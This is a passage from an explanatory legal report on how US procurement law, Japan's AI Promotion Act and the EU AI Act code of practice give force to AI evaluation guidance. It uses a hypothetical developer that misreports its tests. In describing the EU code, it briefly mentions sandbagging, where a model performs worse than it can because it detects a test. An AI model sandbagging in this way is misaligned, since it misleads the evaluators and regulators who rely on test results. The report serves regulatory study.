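American suppliers face an additional risk if they falsely claim to have followed a requirement. The False Claims Act applies to anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for government money or makes a false statement that is material to one. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a company cannot escape liability by deliberately not checking whether its claims are true, but an honest mistake does not make it liable.

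The government can recover three times its loss, plus a penalty of roughly $14,000 to $29,000 (at 2025 rates) for each false claim. Private people can also sue on its behalf and keep part of the money, normally 15 to 25 per cent if the government takes over the case. Private suits matter for AI testing because an employee who ran the evaluation may be the only person who knows the report is wrong.

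Suppose the health agency pays Larkfield $5 million over two years for a model that would have been worth that much with the promised testing and safeguards. Larkfield knowingly misreports the tests, and a court finds that the model was worth only $3 million. The calculation would be:

- loss: $5 million − $3 million = $2 million
- trebled: $2 million × 3 = $6 million
- penalties, if Larkfield sent 24 false monthly invoices: about $0.34 million to $0.69 million
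- total: about $6.3 million to $6.7 million

In an ordinary breach-of-contract claim, the agency could expect to recover about $2 million. If Larkfield reported the violation promptly and cooperated fully, a court could reduce the multiple from three to two, lowering the $6 million to $4 million.

The government has used the False Claims Act to enforce SP 800-171. In March 2025 MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle allegations about its cybersecurity. According to the Justice Department, the company had reported a compliance score of 104 out of 110 in 2021. An outside consultant told the company in July 2022 that the correct score was −142, but the company did not update it until June 2023, some months after receiving a subpoena. A contract that required AI benchmark scores could expose a developer to the same kind of case.

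The false statement must also be material, meaning it could naturally influence the decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court called this standard "demanding" and held that whether a contract calls a requirement a condition of payment is relevant but not decisive. The instruction in M-26-04 to label requirements as material will therefore help the government but does not guarantee that it will win. The Court added that the government weakens its case considerably if it pays in full while knowing about the violation.

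For that reason, Larkfield's score without an interval would make a weak False Claims Act case. Anyone who reads the report can see that the interval is missing, and an agency that keeps paying has more or less accepted the omission. Larkfield would face more legal risk if it claimed to have asked each question five times but had asked it only once, because the agency could not detect the lie from the report.

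Even then, materiality might be hard to prove. Larkfield's interval would have included its threshold of 65 with either one run or five, so the company could argue the agency would have made the same decision either way. The government would have a much stronger case if Larkfield had hidden a second test in which the model scored 70.

### What purchasing rules leave out

A contract binds only the companies that sign it or accept its flow-down terms. If Larkfield sells its model only to the public, these rules don't affect it. A company that sells to the government may supply a separate version, and tests of that version may reveal little about the public one. Developers can also decline government work if the testing costs more than the contract is worth. A small developer is more likely to do this than one that hopes to supply every federal agency.

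Many agencies buy through resellers or software companies that build someone else's model into their products. OMB acknowledges that what these vendors can disclose depends on how much the developer will cooperate. The GSA clause partly addresses this through flow-downs, but Legal 500 warns that contractors remain responsible even for models they do not control. If a reseller promised an error bar and Larkfield refused to supply one, the agency's claim would be against the reseller.

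The rules also have many exceptions. Under M-25-21, an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement, including the testing requirement, after finding in writing that meeting it would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must normally publish a summary. Small pilot programmes are exempt if the officer certifies them. Neither M-25-21 nor M-26-04 covers national security systems, where a mistaken evaluation could do some of the worst damage. M-26-04 also doesn't require agencies to apply its terms to models they obtain under a free open-source licence.

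Agencies may hesitate to enforce the terms they do have. Suspending a model disrupts the work of an agency that uses it daily, and the agency may have no good replacement. The GSA clause is meant to reduce this dependence with rules on exporting data and moving to another supplier, but retraining staff and testing a new product still take time.

Political priorities can also change the requirements. M-25-21 replaced a Biden administration memorandum that was about a year old, and M-26-04 will expire in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. SP 800-171 has lasted longer partly because the Pentagon put it into its acquisition regulation, which is harder to amend.

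The last difficulty is deciding which version of the guide is binding. The Pentagon's clause originally required contractors to follow whichever version of SP 800-171 was in effect when it issued the solicitation. In May 2024, shortly before NIST published Revision 3, the Pentagon issued a class deviation that fixed the requirement at Revision 2. The deviation spared contractors from changing course while preparing for CMMC, but once Revision 3 came out, the binding text was no longer NIST's current advice.

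AI testing methods are changing much faster than password rules, so a fixed version of AI 800-2 could become outdated during a single contract. If Larkfield's contract named the January 2026 draft, Larkfield would have to keep following it even after NIST corrected a mistake in it, unless the parties amended the contract. The agency could instead require "the latest version", but Larkfield would then be promising to follow a document NIST had not yet written, and would probably charge more for the risk.

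## Japan's AI Promotion Act and its duty to cooperate

Under Article 7 of Japan's AI Promotion Act, businesses "must cooperate" with the government's AI measures. Unlike a purchasing rule, this duty applies whether or not a business has signed a contract, and in principle it could require companies to follow an evaluation guide. But the Act contains no penalties and no power to issue orders, and it never mentions the Japan AI Safety Institute. Officials can ask a company to test its models as the institute recommends, but they cannot punish it for declining.

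### A law to promote AI

The Act is a framework law, a kind of Japanese statute that sets principles for a policy area and requires the government to make a plan for it. Its official English title is the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology. Most of its 28 articles set out tasks for the government.

In January 2025 the Cabinet Office explained the bill to the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which checks government bills. The Cabinet Office's explanatory notes suggest that the drafters did not aim for a strict law because they worried that Japan was falling behind in developing and using AI. They saw public anxiety as part of the problem. In a 2024 survey, about 80 per cent of people who had used AI felt more hope than anxiety about its spread, while about 70 per cent of those who had not used it felt more anxiety than hope.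 The drafters therefore treated safety partly as a way to get more people to use AI.

The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed the Act on 28 May 2025. Most of it came into force on 4 June, including the articles on cooperation, guidelines and investigations. The remaining chapters, which came into force on 1 September, provide for an AI Basic Plan, which sets out the government's programme, and an AI Strategic Headquarters made up of the prime minister and all the other ministers.

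### What the verbs require

The drafters chose different verbs for different people:

| Article | Who has the duty or power | Verb | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 8 | Research institutions and citizens | *Tsutomeru*: "endeavour" to cooperate | A duty to make efforts |
| 7 | Businesses that use AI or offer AI products | *Shinakereba naranai*: "must" cooperate | A duty to cooperate, with no penalty |
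| 13 and 16 | The national government | *Mono to suru*: "is to" take measures | A task, with wide discretion over how to do it |
| 25(1) | The headquarters, towards public bodies | *Motomeru*: may "request" materials and explanations | A formal request within the public sector |
| 25(2) | The headquarters, towards anyone else | *Irai suru*: may "ask for" cooperation | A favour that the other person can decline |

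A person with a duty to make efforts (*doryoku gimu*) has to try but does not have to succeed, and Japanese statutes rarely attach a penalty to such a duty. Under Article 7, businesses only have to endeavour to use AI to become more efficient and create new industries, but they "must" cooperate with government measures. According to the explanatory notes, the second verb is stronger because businesses help bring research into everyday use.

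The duty is not enforceable, despite the stronger verb. In Japanese regulatory law, an enforceable obligation normally specifies what a company must do, names an authority that can order the company to do it, and sets a penalty for defying the order. Japan's personal information law does all three. The Personal Information Protection Commission can order a company to correct certain violations, and a company that defies the order faces a fine of up to ¥100 million. Article 7 only requires businesses to cooperate with "measures", a word that could cover many things, including training courses and surveys.

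The wording also leaves some doubt about which refusals would breach Article 7. The duty is to cooperate with measures the state carries out under Article 4, which gives it the job of making AI policy "comprehensively and systematically". A company could argue that these measures are government programmes, not every request from an official. A regulator could reply that a programme is made up of individual requests. With no order or fine for a company to challenge, a court may never have to decide the question.

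The duty applies even to companies that only use a chatbot at work, according to One Asia Lawyers Group's newsletter *日本の AI 法制* (2026). In April 2025 the responsible minister told the Diet that it also covers foreign companies doing business with people in Japan. A developer that both researches and sells models has to "endeavour" to cooperate as a research institution and "must" cooperate as a business, so it cannot avoid the stronger duty by calling itself a laboratory.

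### From the institute's guide to a company

The Japan AI Safety Institute presents its *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド* (*Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety*, 2024) as a set of considerations that developers "can reference" when they test a system. The institute updated the guide to version 1.20 in July 2026 to cover AI agents.

The guide fits most naturally under Article 12, which requires the government to help researchers and businesses share facilities, data and other "intellectual foundations". According to the explanatory notes, these include standards and methods of testing and evaluation. On this reading, the government's job is to make good methods available, and companies can decide whether to use them.

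Article 13 offers a more direct route because it requires the government to issue guidelines in line with international norms. The result is the Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters' *Guideline for Ensuring the Appropriateness of Research & Development and Utilization* (2025). The Cabinet Office's call for public comments was open from 5 to 11 December, and the ministers adopted the guideline on 19 December at a meeting that lasted ten minutes, according to the headquarters' minutes.

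Under the guideline, businesses should involve senior management in setting up monitoring and evaluation, and assess the risk that people will use their AI for crime. The guideline does not set an absolute standard of appropriateness. According to One Asia Lawyers Group's summary, businesses should draw on international norms such as the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, international standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, and "various guidelines". The last category could easily include the institute's guides, but the summary does not name them. A company could also follow the guideline by testing its models with another reasonable method.

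Akiko Murakami, the institute's head, was a member of the government's expert panel when it was discussing the draft guideline, according to the panel's minutes for 5 December. She could therefore bring the institute's ideas into the text even if the text does not cite the institute's guides.

In its *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025), Japan's Cabinet promised to strengthen the institute. The law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2026) summarises the purpose as "to conduct technical evaluations and implement risk-based measures". Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025) reported the planned increase in staff while the plan was still a draft. These are government commitments about its own institute and place no duties on companies.

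The AI Guidelines for Business are more practical. Two ministries first published them in April 2024, before the Act existed. They contain checklists for developers, providers and users of AI, and version 1.2, published on 31 March 2026, added the risks of AI agents and of physical AI, such as robots. The explanatory notes cite the Guidelines as an existing example of what Article 13 means by a guideline. The drafters saw no problem with guidelines that lack coercive force, because the international norms behind them do not require governments to use coercion.

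The institute took the main headings of its 2024 evaluation guide, such as safety, fairness and transparency, from the Guidelines for Business, so the influence has run largely from the ministries' document to the institute's. Anyone relying on a link in the other direction would also face a mismatch between versions, because the ministries issued version 1.2 of the Guidelines nearly four months before the institute updated its guide.

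The government has used ordinary official letters to spread the Article 13 guideline. In a March 2026 notice, the health ministry asked the Japan Hospital Association to circulate it to members to encourage "voluntary and proactive" efforts. The government describes the guideline as voluntary, and the ministry's request does not make it compulsory. Hospitals that use AI are businesses under Article 7 and so have a duty to cooperate, but at most that duty would cover receiving and considering the document.

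### Article 16 and administrative guidance

Article 16 gives the government its main tool for dealing with an individual company. It directs the state to gather information about AI, analyse cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and do other useful research. Based on the results, the state "is to" give companies guidance, advice and information, or take "other necessary measures". The drafters had fairly modest activities in mind, such as questionnaires, warnings to the public and reviews of existing rules. The article gives officials no right to enter an office, seize documents or make a company hand over a model.

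In Japan, this is called administrative guidance (*gyōsei shidō*). An official asks a particular company to do something without ordering it to, and the company usually complies. Ministries do not need a specific statutory power for this as long as the request falls within their responsibilities. Article 16 therefore adds less power than it appears to, though a company may find it harder to dismiss a request backed by statute.

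Administrative guidance has worked best when a ministry also controlled something a company needed. In 1965 the Ministry of International Trade and Industry asked steelmakers to cut production. Sumitomo Metal refused, so the ministry threatened to restrict its imports of coking coal, and the company soon gave way.

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1993 limits this kind of pressure:

- Officials can achieve the aim of their guidance only through the other party's voluntary cooperation, and they must not treat a person worse for refusing (Article 32).
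- Officials with licensing powers must not force compliance by hinting that they will use those powers when they cannot or do not intend to (Article 34).
- Officials must make clear the purpose and content of the guidance and who is responsible for it, and must normally put it in writing if the recipient asks (Article 35).

The courts had set similar limits before the 1993 act. Tokyo had delayed a developer's building approval while urging the company to settle a dispute with the neighbours. In 1985, the Supreme Court held that, unless there were special circumstances, the delay became unlawful once the developer had clearly refused to keep cooperating, and Tokyo had to pay damages.

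Article 7 of the AI Promotion Act, which says businesses "must cooperate", is in some tension with the 1993 act, which makes cooperation with guidance voluntary. One Asia Lawyers Group warns that a company that does not cooperate could receive guidance or other measures under Article 16. That is possible, but Article 16 does not make a breach of Article 7 a condition for guidance or a reason for harsher treatment. The two statutes are compatible if Article 7 states a responsibility and the 1993 act prevents officials from punishing a company that neglects it.

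### Public naming

Officials may still be able to embarrass a company by naming it publicly. One Asia Lawyers Group cites press reports that the government is considering this in some cases. The AI Promotion Act has no provision on naming companies, whereas some other Japanese statutes expressly let a ministry publish the name of a company that ignores a formal recommendation.

Whether naming is legal would probably depend on its purpose. If a model was producing fraudulent messages, officials could plausibly name it to warn the public, and the explanatory notes mention such warnings. Publishing a list of companies that refused to fill in a questionnaire would look much more like punishment for not cooperating, which Article 32 forbids.

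The government can also be liable for misleading announcements. After a food poisoning outbreak in 1996, the health minister announced that radish sprouts from one producer might be the cause. Growers across the country lost sales and sued. In 2003 the Tokyo High Court accepted that the government could publish such information without specific statutory authority, but it awarded damages because the ambiguous announcement had misled the public. An announcement about a model's test results could easily mislead the public too, since the results are often uncertain and readers may remember only the company's name.

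### Larkfield in Japan

Suppose Larkfield sells its model in Japan and publishes the same safety report, which gives a score of 62 per cent without a confidence interval. It has not broken the AI Promotion Act, because neither Article 7 nor the Article 13 guideline requires one.

The Cabinet Office could then send developers a survey under Article 16 and ask Larkfield how many times it ran each question. It would have to rely on the general power to gather information and do research, because nobody has been harmed and there is no "case" to analyse. If Larkfield ignored the survey, officials could reasonably say that it had failed to cooperate with a government measure. They could write again, meet the company's managers, and advise it in writing to report an interval, as good evaluation practice recommends.

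Larkfield could still refuse, with some respectable arguments. When a committee of the Diet's lower house approved the bill, it attached a resolution asking the government to protect trade secrets and avoid imposing excessive burdens or demands for disclosure. Officials would find the resolution awkward to ignore, even though it is not law.

If the Cabinet Office decided to publish something, the safest statement would be that Larkfield's report gives no margin of error, which anyone can check. A statement that the model "may exceed the company's danger threshold" would be true in a sense, because the confidence interval around the score includes the threshold. But it could lead people to think that officials had found the model dangerous, and Larkfield's lawyers would no doubt cite the radish sprout case.

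A customer or competitor could not sue Larkfield for breaching Article 7 either, since the duty is to cooperate with the state.

### How the government has used its powers

Outsiders can't easily tell how often the government has used Article 16, because surveys attract little attention and guidance can remain private. One Asia Lawyers Group's review of developments up to August 2026 mentions no company that had received guidance under the article. The second Basic Plan, which the Cabinet adopted on 14 July 2026, calls for "more agile" use of the article. That wording suggests officials had been using it for research but thought the work was too slow.

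The government has made public requests to AI companies since the Act came into force. In October 2025 it asked OpenAI not to infringe the copyright of Japanese anime and manga with its video generator Sora 2. In January 2026 it asked X to improve its safeguards after people used its Grok chatbot to make sexualised images of real people. Officials could have made either request without Article 16. Both requests concerned harmful outputs that anyone could see, so they are weak evidence of whether a company would change its testing methods because the government asked.

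### Do companies comply without penalties?

Supporters of the Japanese approach argue that companies generally follow official requests even when they can refuse, because they have reason to protect their reputation and stay on good terms with the ministries. They add that a guideline is easier to update than a statute. There is some evidence of voluntary cooperation in AI. In April 2025, nineteen organisations, seven of them Japanese companies, published the first reports on how they follow the Hiroshima Process's code of conduct, and the total had reached 24 by December. But these organisations chose to take part, and they report on their own practices, so the numbers do not show how a company would respond to a request it disliked.

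OpenAI and X both made changes around the time of the Japanese requests, but it is hard to attribute much of this to the requests. OpenAI had already promised rights holders more control over Sora, and X was under pressure from regulators in several other countries, some of which could impose fines.

The COVID-19 pandemic was a larger test of compliance without penalties. In the spring of 2020 Japanese governors could ask businesses to close but could not fine them, and most businesses closed. Some pachinko parlours (gambling arcades) stayed open, so Osaka and other prefectures published their names, but the publicity drew queues of customers to some of them. The government still wanted a penalty for businesses that refused to close, and in February 2021 the Diet introduced fines of up to ¥300,000 for defying an order during a state of emergency.

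A single holdout matters more for AI than for pachinko, because a few developers make the most capable models. The government achieves most of what it wants when 95 per cent of pachinko shops close. Careful testing by 19 out of 20 AI developers would still leave it far from its goal if the remaining developer had the most dangerous model.

Critics can also point out that the government lacks the means to find out what a developer has done. It can ask for test records, but it cannot compel the company to produce them and cannot check that they are complete. Existing laws on crime, copyright and personal information carry penalties, so officials can act once an AI system causes certain kinds of harm, but those laws are much less useful for discovering a dangerous capability before release.

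The ruling Liberal Democratic Party seems to recognise this gap. In its December 2025 urgent proposal on the AI Safety Institute, the party called for the institute to become a body that the world's developers entrust with evaluating advanced models before release. It proposed that Japan sign cooperation agreements with the main developers to achieve this. The party would have had little need to propose agreements if the duty in Article 7 already gave the institute access to models.

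The government has left open the possibility of making the Act stricter. Committees in both houses of the Diet asked it to consider regulation proportionate to the risk if new dangers arise that existing laws and guidelines cannot handle. In the second Basic Plan, the government promises to keep reviewing the Act, and One Asia Lawyers Group sees the current law as a first step toward tighter rules. A Cabinet Office paper from April 2026 lists working groups on institutional reform and on strengthening the institute, but neither topic commits the government to mandatory testing.

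Japan has made soft duties binding before. The Equal Employment Opportunity Act of 1985 only required employers to endeavour to treat women equally in hiring and promotion. In 1997 the Diet replaced this with a ban on discrimination, which took effect in 1999. If the AI Promotion Act changed at the same pace, Larkfield would not have to answer the survey until about 2039.

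## Technical standards and the EU code of practice

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them. The European Commission can fine a developer that refuses to answer questions about its tests, whereas Larkfield could ignore a survey from the Japanese government without penalty. The Act leaves the details of these evaluations to technical standards and, until those exist, to a code of practice. An institute's guidance could gain legal force through either. So far the code names no institute's testing guide, and the European standards closest to completion cover other subjects.

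### How a guide becomes a standard

A technical standard is a document that a recognised body adopts through an agreed procedure, such as a method for measuring the strength of steel. The main international committee for AI standards belongs jointly to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its members are national standards bodies, such as ANSI for the United States. An AI safety institute is not a member, so it has to persuade its national body to put forward its text or send staff to take part as experts. The usual steps are:

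1. A national body proposes a project, often with a draft attached, and the members vote on whether to start it.
2. A working group of experts revises the draft.
3. The committee comments on successive versions until most objections are settled.
4. The national bodies vote on the final text, which needs the support of two thirds of the committee's participating members.
5. A legislature, regulator or buyer refers to the published standard in a law or contract.

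The first four steps often take about three years and produce a voluntary document, which gains legal force only at the fifth step. By then the committee may have changed the text so much that a company following the original guide would not meet the standard.

Britain has taken a voluntary text on AI security through most of these steps. In 2024 the UK government's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* proposed a voluntary code of practice that officials would take to a global standards organisation. The government published the code in January 2025. ETSI, a European standards body with members worldwide, issued a technical specification based on the code that April and later developed the specification into a European standard. The process was quick, but the code covers protecting AI systems from attackers and does not explain how to measure what a model can do.

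The clearest contribution to evaluation standards from a government body is NIST's "zero drafts" project, which began in 2025. NIST collects comments, writes a preliminary text and offers it to a standards body as a starting point. In July 2025, NIST published an outline for a standard on testing and evaluating AI. Nobody appears to have submitted AI 800-2 itself to a standards body.

| Text | Subject | Stage |
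|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 4213 | Measuring how well a model sorts items into classes | Published in 2022 |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Overview of testing AI systems | Published in 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 42119-7 | Red teaming | In development in 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 42119-8 | Assessing the quality of text-generating systems | In development in 2025 |
| NIST zero draft | Testing and evaluation of AI | Outline published in July 2025 |
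| prEN 18286 | Quality management for high-risk AI systems | Public enquiry from October 2025 |

### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

The AI Act gives special status to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies adopt at the Commission's request. An ISO/IEC standard does not have this status, however widely developers follow it. According to a document from the European Ombudsman, the EU has set "essential requirements" in legislation and left the technical details to standards since 1985.

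JTC 21, a joint committee of two European standards bodies, drafts the AI standards. It can adopt or adapt an ISO/IEC text, but that alone does not make the result a harmonised standard with legal effect. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission reviews each published standard to check that it accurately reflects the Act. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

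From then on, a developer that follows the standard benefits from a presumption of conformity, which means the law presumes that its model meets the matching obligations (the provision is reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*). The developer only has to show that it followed the standard. The Commission would then have to prove that the developer had broken the Act anyway. The presumption covers only what the standard covers, so a standard on benchmarks would not help a developer show that it had done enough red teaming.

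Harmonised standards remain voluntary, but the EU's Court of Justice held in *James Elliott Construction* (2016) that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law. An evaluation guide that became a harmonised standard would therefore have a legal status that AI 800-2 has never had.

No harmonised standard for evaluating general-purpose models appears to be in force. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of the Commission's standardisation page, current work focuses mainly on high-risk systems, such as those used in critical infrastructure or law enforcement. The quality management standard, prEN 18286, was the first to reach public enquiry, on 30 October 2025.

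The Commission can also bypass the standards bodies. Under Article 41 of the AI Act, it can adopt "common specifications" for general-purpose models if, for example, the standards bodies reject its request or miss the deadline. These carry the same presumption of conformity, and a developer that departs from them must justify its own method as at least equivalent. The Commission could copy passages from an institute's guide into a common specification, which would bring them into law more directly than three years of committee work.

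### The duty to evaluate

The evaluation duty covers general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A general-purpose model can perform many tasks, and systemic risk means the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it, but the developer can contest this.

Article 55, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, requires the developer to evaluate the model "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". It must also conduct and document adversarial testing. Other parts of the article require the developer to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

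"Standardised" in Article 55 could mean that a standards body has adopted the protocol, or only that evaluators apply it consistently. The second meaning seems more likely, because under the first, developers would struggle to comply until the standards bodies had finished their work. Under the second meaning, a developer could cite AI 800-2 as a standardised protocol for benchmarks. But AI 800-2 does not cover adversarial testing, so following it could not satisfy Article 55 by itself.

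### What the code asks of developers

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* gives developers a more detailed way to show that they comply. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains the evaluation commitments. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the chapter the clearest statement to date of how the EU expects advanced developers to test their models.

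| Subject | What a signatory commits to do |
|---|---|
| Timing | Run lighter tests throughout development and a full risk assessment before release |
| Methods | Use at least state-of-the-art evaluations, including open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour |
| Rigour | Ensure internal validity, external validity and reproducibility |
| Elicitation | Draw out the model's abilities at least as well as a relevant attacker could |
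| Safeguards | Test whether they work, including when someone tries to defeat them |
| Resources | Give testers enough time, staff, computing power and access; at least 20 working days suits most cases |
| Outside testing | Have qualified independent evaluators test the model, with two exceptions |
| Release | Proceed only if the risks are acceptable after allowing a safety margin |
| Reporting | Give the AI Office all relevant results, the methods and at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation |

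The glossary gives examples of how to meet these commitments. A signatory can show internal validity with large enough samples, measures of statistical significance and repeated runs under different conditions. It can show reproducibility by giving the AI Office its data and code, or by having an independent group reproduce the result. A signatory may choose other methods instead.

The code is more demanding than AI 800-2 in several places. Under the code, testers should, where appropriate, have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and to the reasoning it writes before answering. They should also use techniques that reduce the chance of sandbagging, in which a model performs worse than it can because it detects a test. Careful benchmarking alone would meet only a small part of the code.

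The commitment on outside testing has two exceptions. A developer can skip the testing if the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also skip the testing if it searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. A developer could try to exploit this second exception by offering evaluators unattractive terms, though the code calls for real efforts to find one, such as a public call open for 20 working days.

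After release, signatories also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model for further research. They promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally not to delay publication of the findings by more than 30 working days. None of the published access agreements protects researchers in this way.

### Whether the code relies on the institutes

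The drafters initially proposed to take account of standards and metrics from AI safety institutes. The final Safety and Security chapter mentions the institutes only once, in its commitment on identifying risks. Signatories must consider relevant information from the AI Office, its scientific panel or "other initiatives, such as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes", provided the AI Office has endorsed them for this purpose. This provision could oblige a signatory to consider the Network's warning about a new danger, but not to use its testing methods.

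The chapter, by Samwald and colleagues, does not name any institute's evaluation guide. It was finished before NIST published its draft of AI 800-2 and a year before the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its best-practice document. But the chapter does cite outside guidance, giving a RAND report on protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) as an example of relevant guidance on security.

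The institutes' guides can still influence how the Commission interprets the code. "State of the art" is an open term that the glossary defines as going beyond best practice, and "best practice" means what developers of these models accept as best. If several institutes recommend confidence intervals and most developers report them, a signatory would have trouble defending a score without them. Signatories must also record why they chose a method, so the AI Office can ask why one of them departed from well-known guidance.

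Under this definition, a developer might follow every recommendation in AI 800-2, whose title describes its contents as steps towards "best practices", and still fall short if the field has since advanced. The code also treats a material improvement in evaluation methods as a possible reason to update a model's risk report, so a new guide could create work for a developer that has already released its model.

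Under the EU code of practice, an institute's tests may matter more than its guides. The code defines an independent external evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. A government institute could probably qualify. A developer might then count a test done under one of the access agreements towards its commitment on external testing, as long as the test met the code's requirements.

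### Signing the code or choosing another method

A developer has the same duties under the AI Act whether or not it signs the code, but signing changes how it shows compliance. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. The Commission must also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

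Under Article 55, only compliance with harmonised standards brings a presumption of conformity, although commentators sometimes write that signing the code does too. Under the code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A signatory that follows the code can therefore still lose a case if the Commission shows that its testing fell short of the Act. Before fining a signatory for breaking one of the code's commitments, the Commission must also find a breach of the Act.

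A developer that does not sign the code must show "alternative adequate means of compliance". The Act does not define the phrase, but in its July 2025 guidelines the Commission suggests comparing the developer's own measures with those in the code and explaining any gaps. The Commission also warns that such a developer may receive more requests for information. The code therefore affects companies that rejected it, because the Commission uses it as a benchmark.

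In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies and organisations that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta, which publicly declined to sign in July 2025, was not on the list, and neither were DeepSeek and Alibaba. The number of signatories is a poor measure of testing, because the safety chapter applies only to the few that develop the most advanced models.

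### Enforcement since August 2026

The obligations for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission acts through its AI Office, which can ask for documents, evaluate a model itself and require a developer to reduce a risk. The office can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

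The most obvious power that AI safety institutes lack is the power to evaluate. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. This access can match that of the developer's own employees. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of the testers' activity, so that the developer cannot learn the questions.

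The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they had with the developer over at least the previous 12 months. An institute with an access agreement might therefore have to explain that relationship before its staff could take part. The Commission can also directly appoint members of its scientific panel, which has 60 experts according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

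In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. To do so, it needs initial evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage, for example to health. Before imposing a fine, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them 29 August, while Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August. Mätzler is a lawyer who represents developers before the AI Office, so he may have seen the requests. One set covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had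 not published detailed summaries of their training data.

Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a request under Article 91 or gives misleading information. This applies even though the requests were titled "Simple request for information", which might suggest that developers could ignore them. The Commission can also fine a developer for breaking the evaluation duty, refusing access to a model or ignoring a required measure.

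The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a turnover T, the cap is max(0.03T, €15 million):

| Worldwide turnover | 3 per cent of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €300 million | €9 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €2 billion | €60 million | €60 million |

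The fixed amount is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies. A developer with a turnover of €300 million could be fined up to 5 per cent of it, compared with up to 3 per cent for one with €2 billion. When setting a fine, the Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission does not appear to have fined a developer under these rules yet. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). He thinks having to stop using a system may hurt a company more than a fine. This is very plausible for a developer that earns most of its money from one model.

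Outsiders have limited ways to start a case. A company that builds a product on someone else's model can complain to the Commission that the model's developer has broken its duties. Ordinary users cannot report poor testing through the general complaints tool, because it does not cover those duties. People who work for or with a developer can report poor testing anonymously through a separate tool, and they are more likely than users to know how the developer ran its tests.

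### Larkfield in the EU

Suppose Larkfield offers its model in the EU, the model is classed as having systemic risk, and Larkfield has signed the code. Its public report still gives only the score of 62 per cent. That might be acceptable, because the code requires only a summary for the public, and only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Larkfield must give the AI Office a much fuller report by the time of release, although the Office can allow a short delay.

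If the confidential report also contains only the score, Larkfield has broken its commitments. The report has to describe how Larkfield ran and scored the test, drew out the model's abilities and handled uncertainty. Larkfield also needs an outside evaluator unless one of the exceptions applies.

Larkfield would find the release even harder to justify. Its policy calls for stronger safeguards at 65 per cent, and the code requires a safety margin that accounts for uncertainty in the test. The 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 7 points either side of the score. If Larkfield used those 7 points as its margin, it would have to add the safeguards at 58 per cent, and its model scored above that, at 62. The code does not set the size of the margin, so Larkfield could defend a smaller one, but it would have to explain its choice.

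The AI Office could then ask how many times Larkfield ran each question, and Larkfield could not safely refuse to answer. If the reply left doubts, the Commission could test the model itself. A result of 70 per cent would give the Commission good reason to require safeguards or restrict the model, but it would not automatically prove a breach, since the Commission's testers might have used a better method.

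If the Commission fined Larkfield for negligently failing to evaluate its model properly, the fine would be for breaching Article 55. Larkfield's failure to follow AI 800-2 would matter only as evidence that its testing fell below the state of the art.

If Larkfield had not signed the code, it could present AI 800-2 as part of its alternative means of compliance, and the Commission would decide whether those means were adequate. Larkfield would need to have followed the draft, which its bare score suggests it did not, and to add adversarial testing and a wider risk assessment. Presenting the guide this way is probably the most direct use a developer could make of an American institute's guidance under European law.

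### Speed and industry influence

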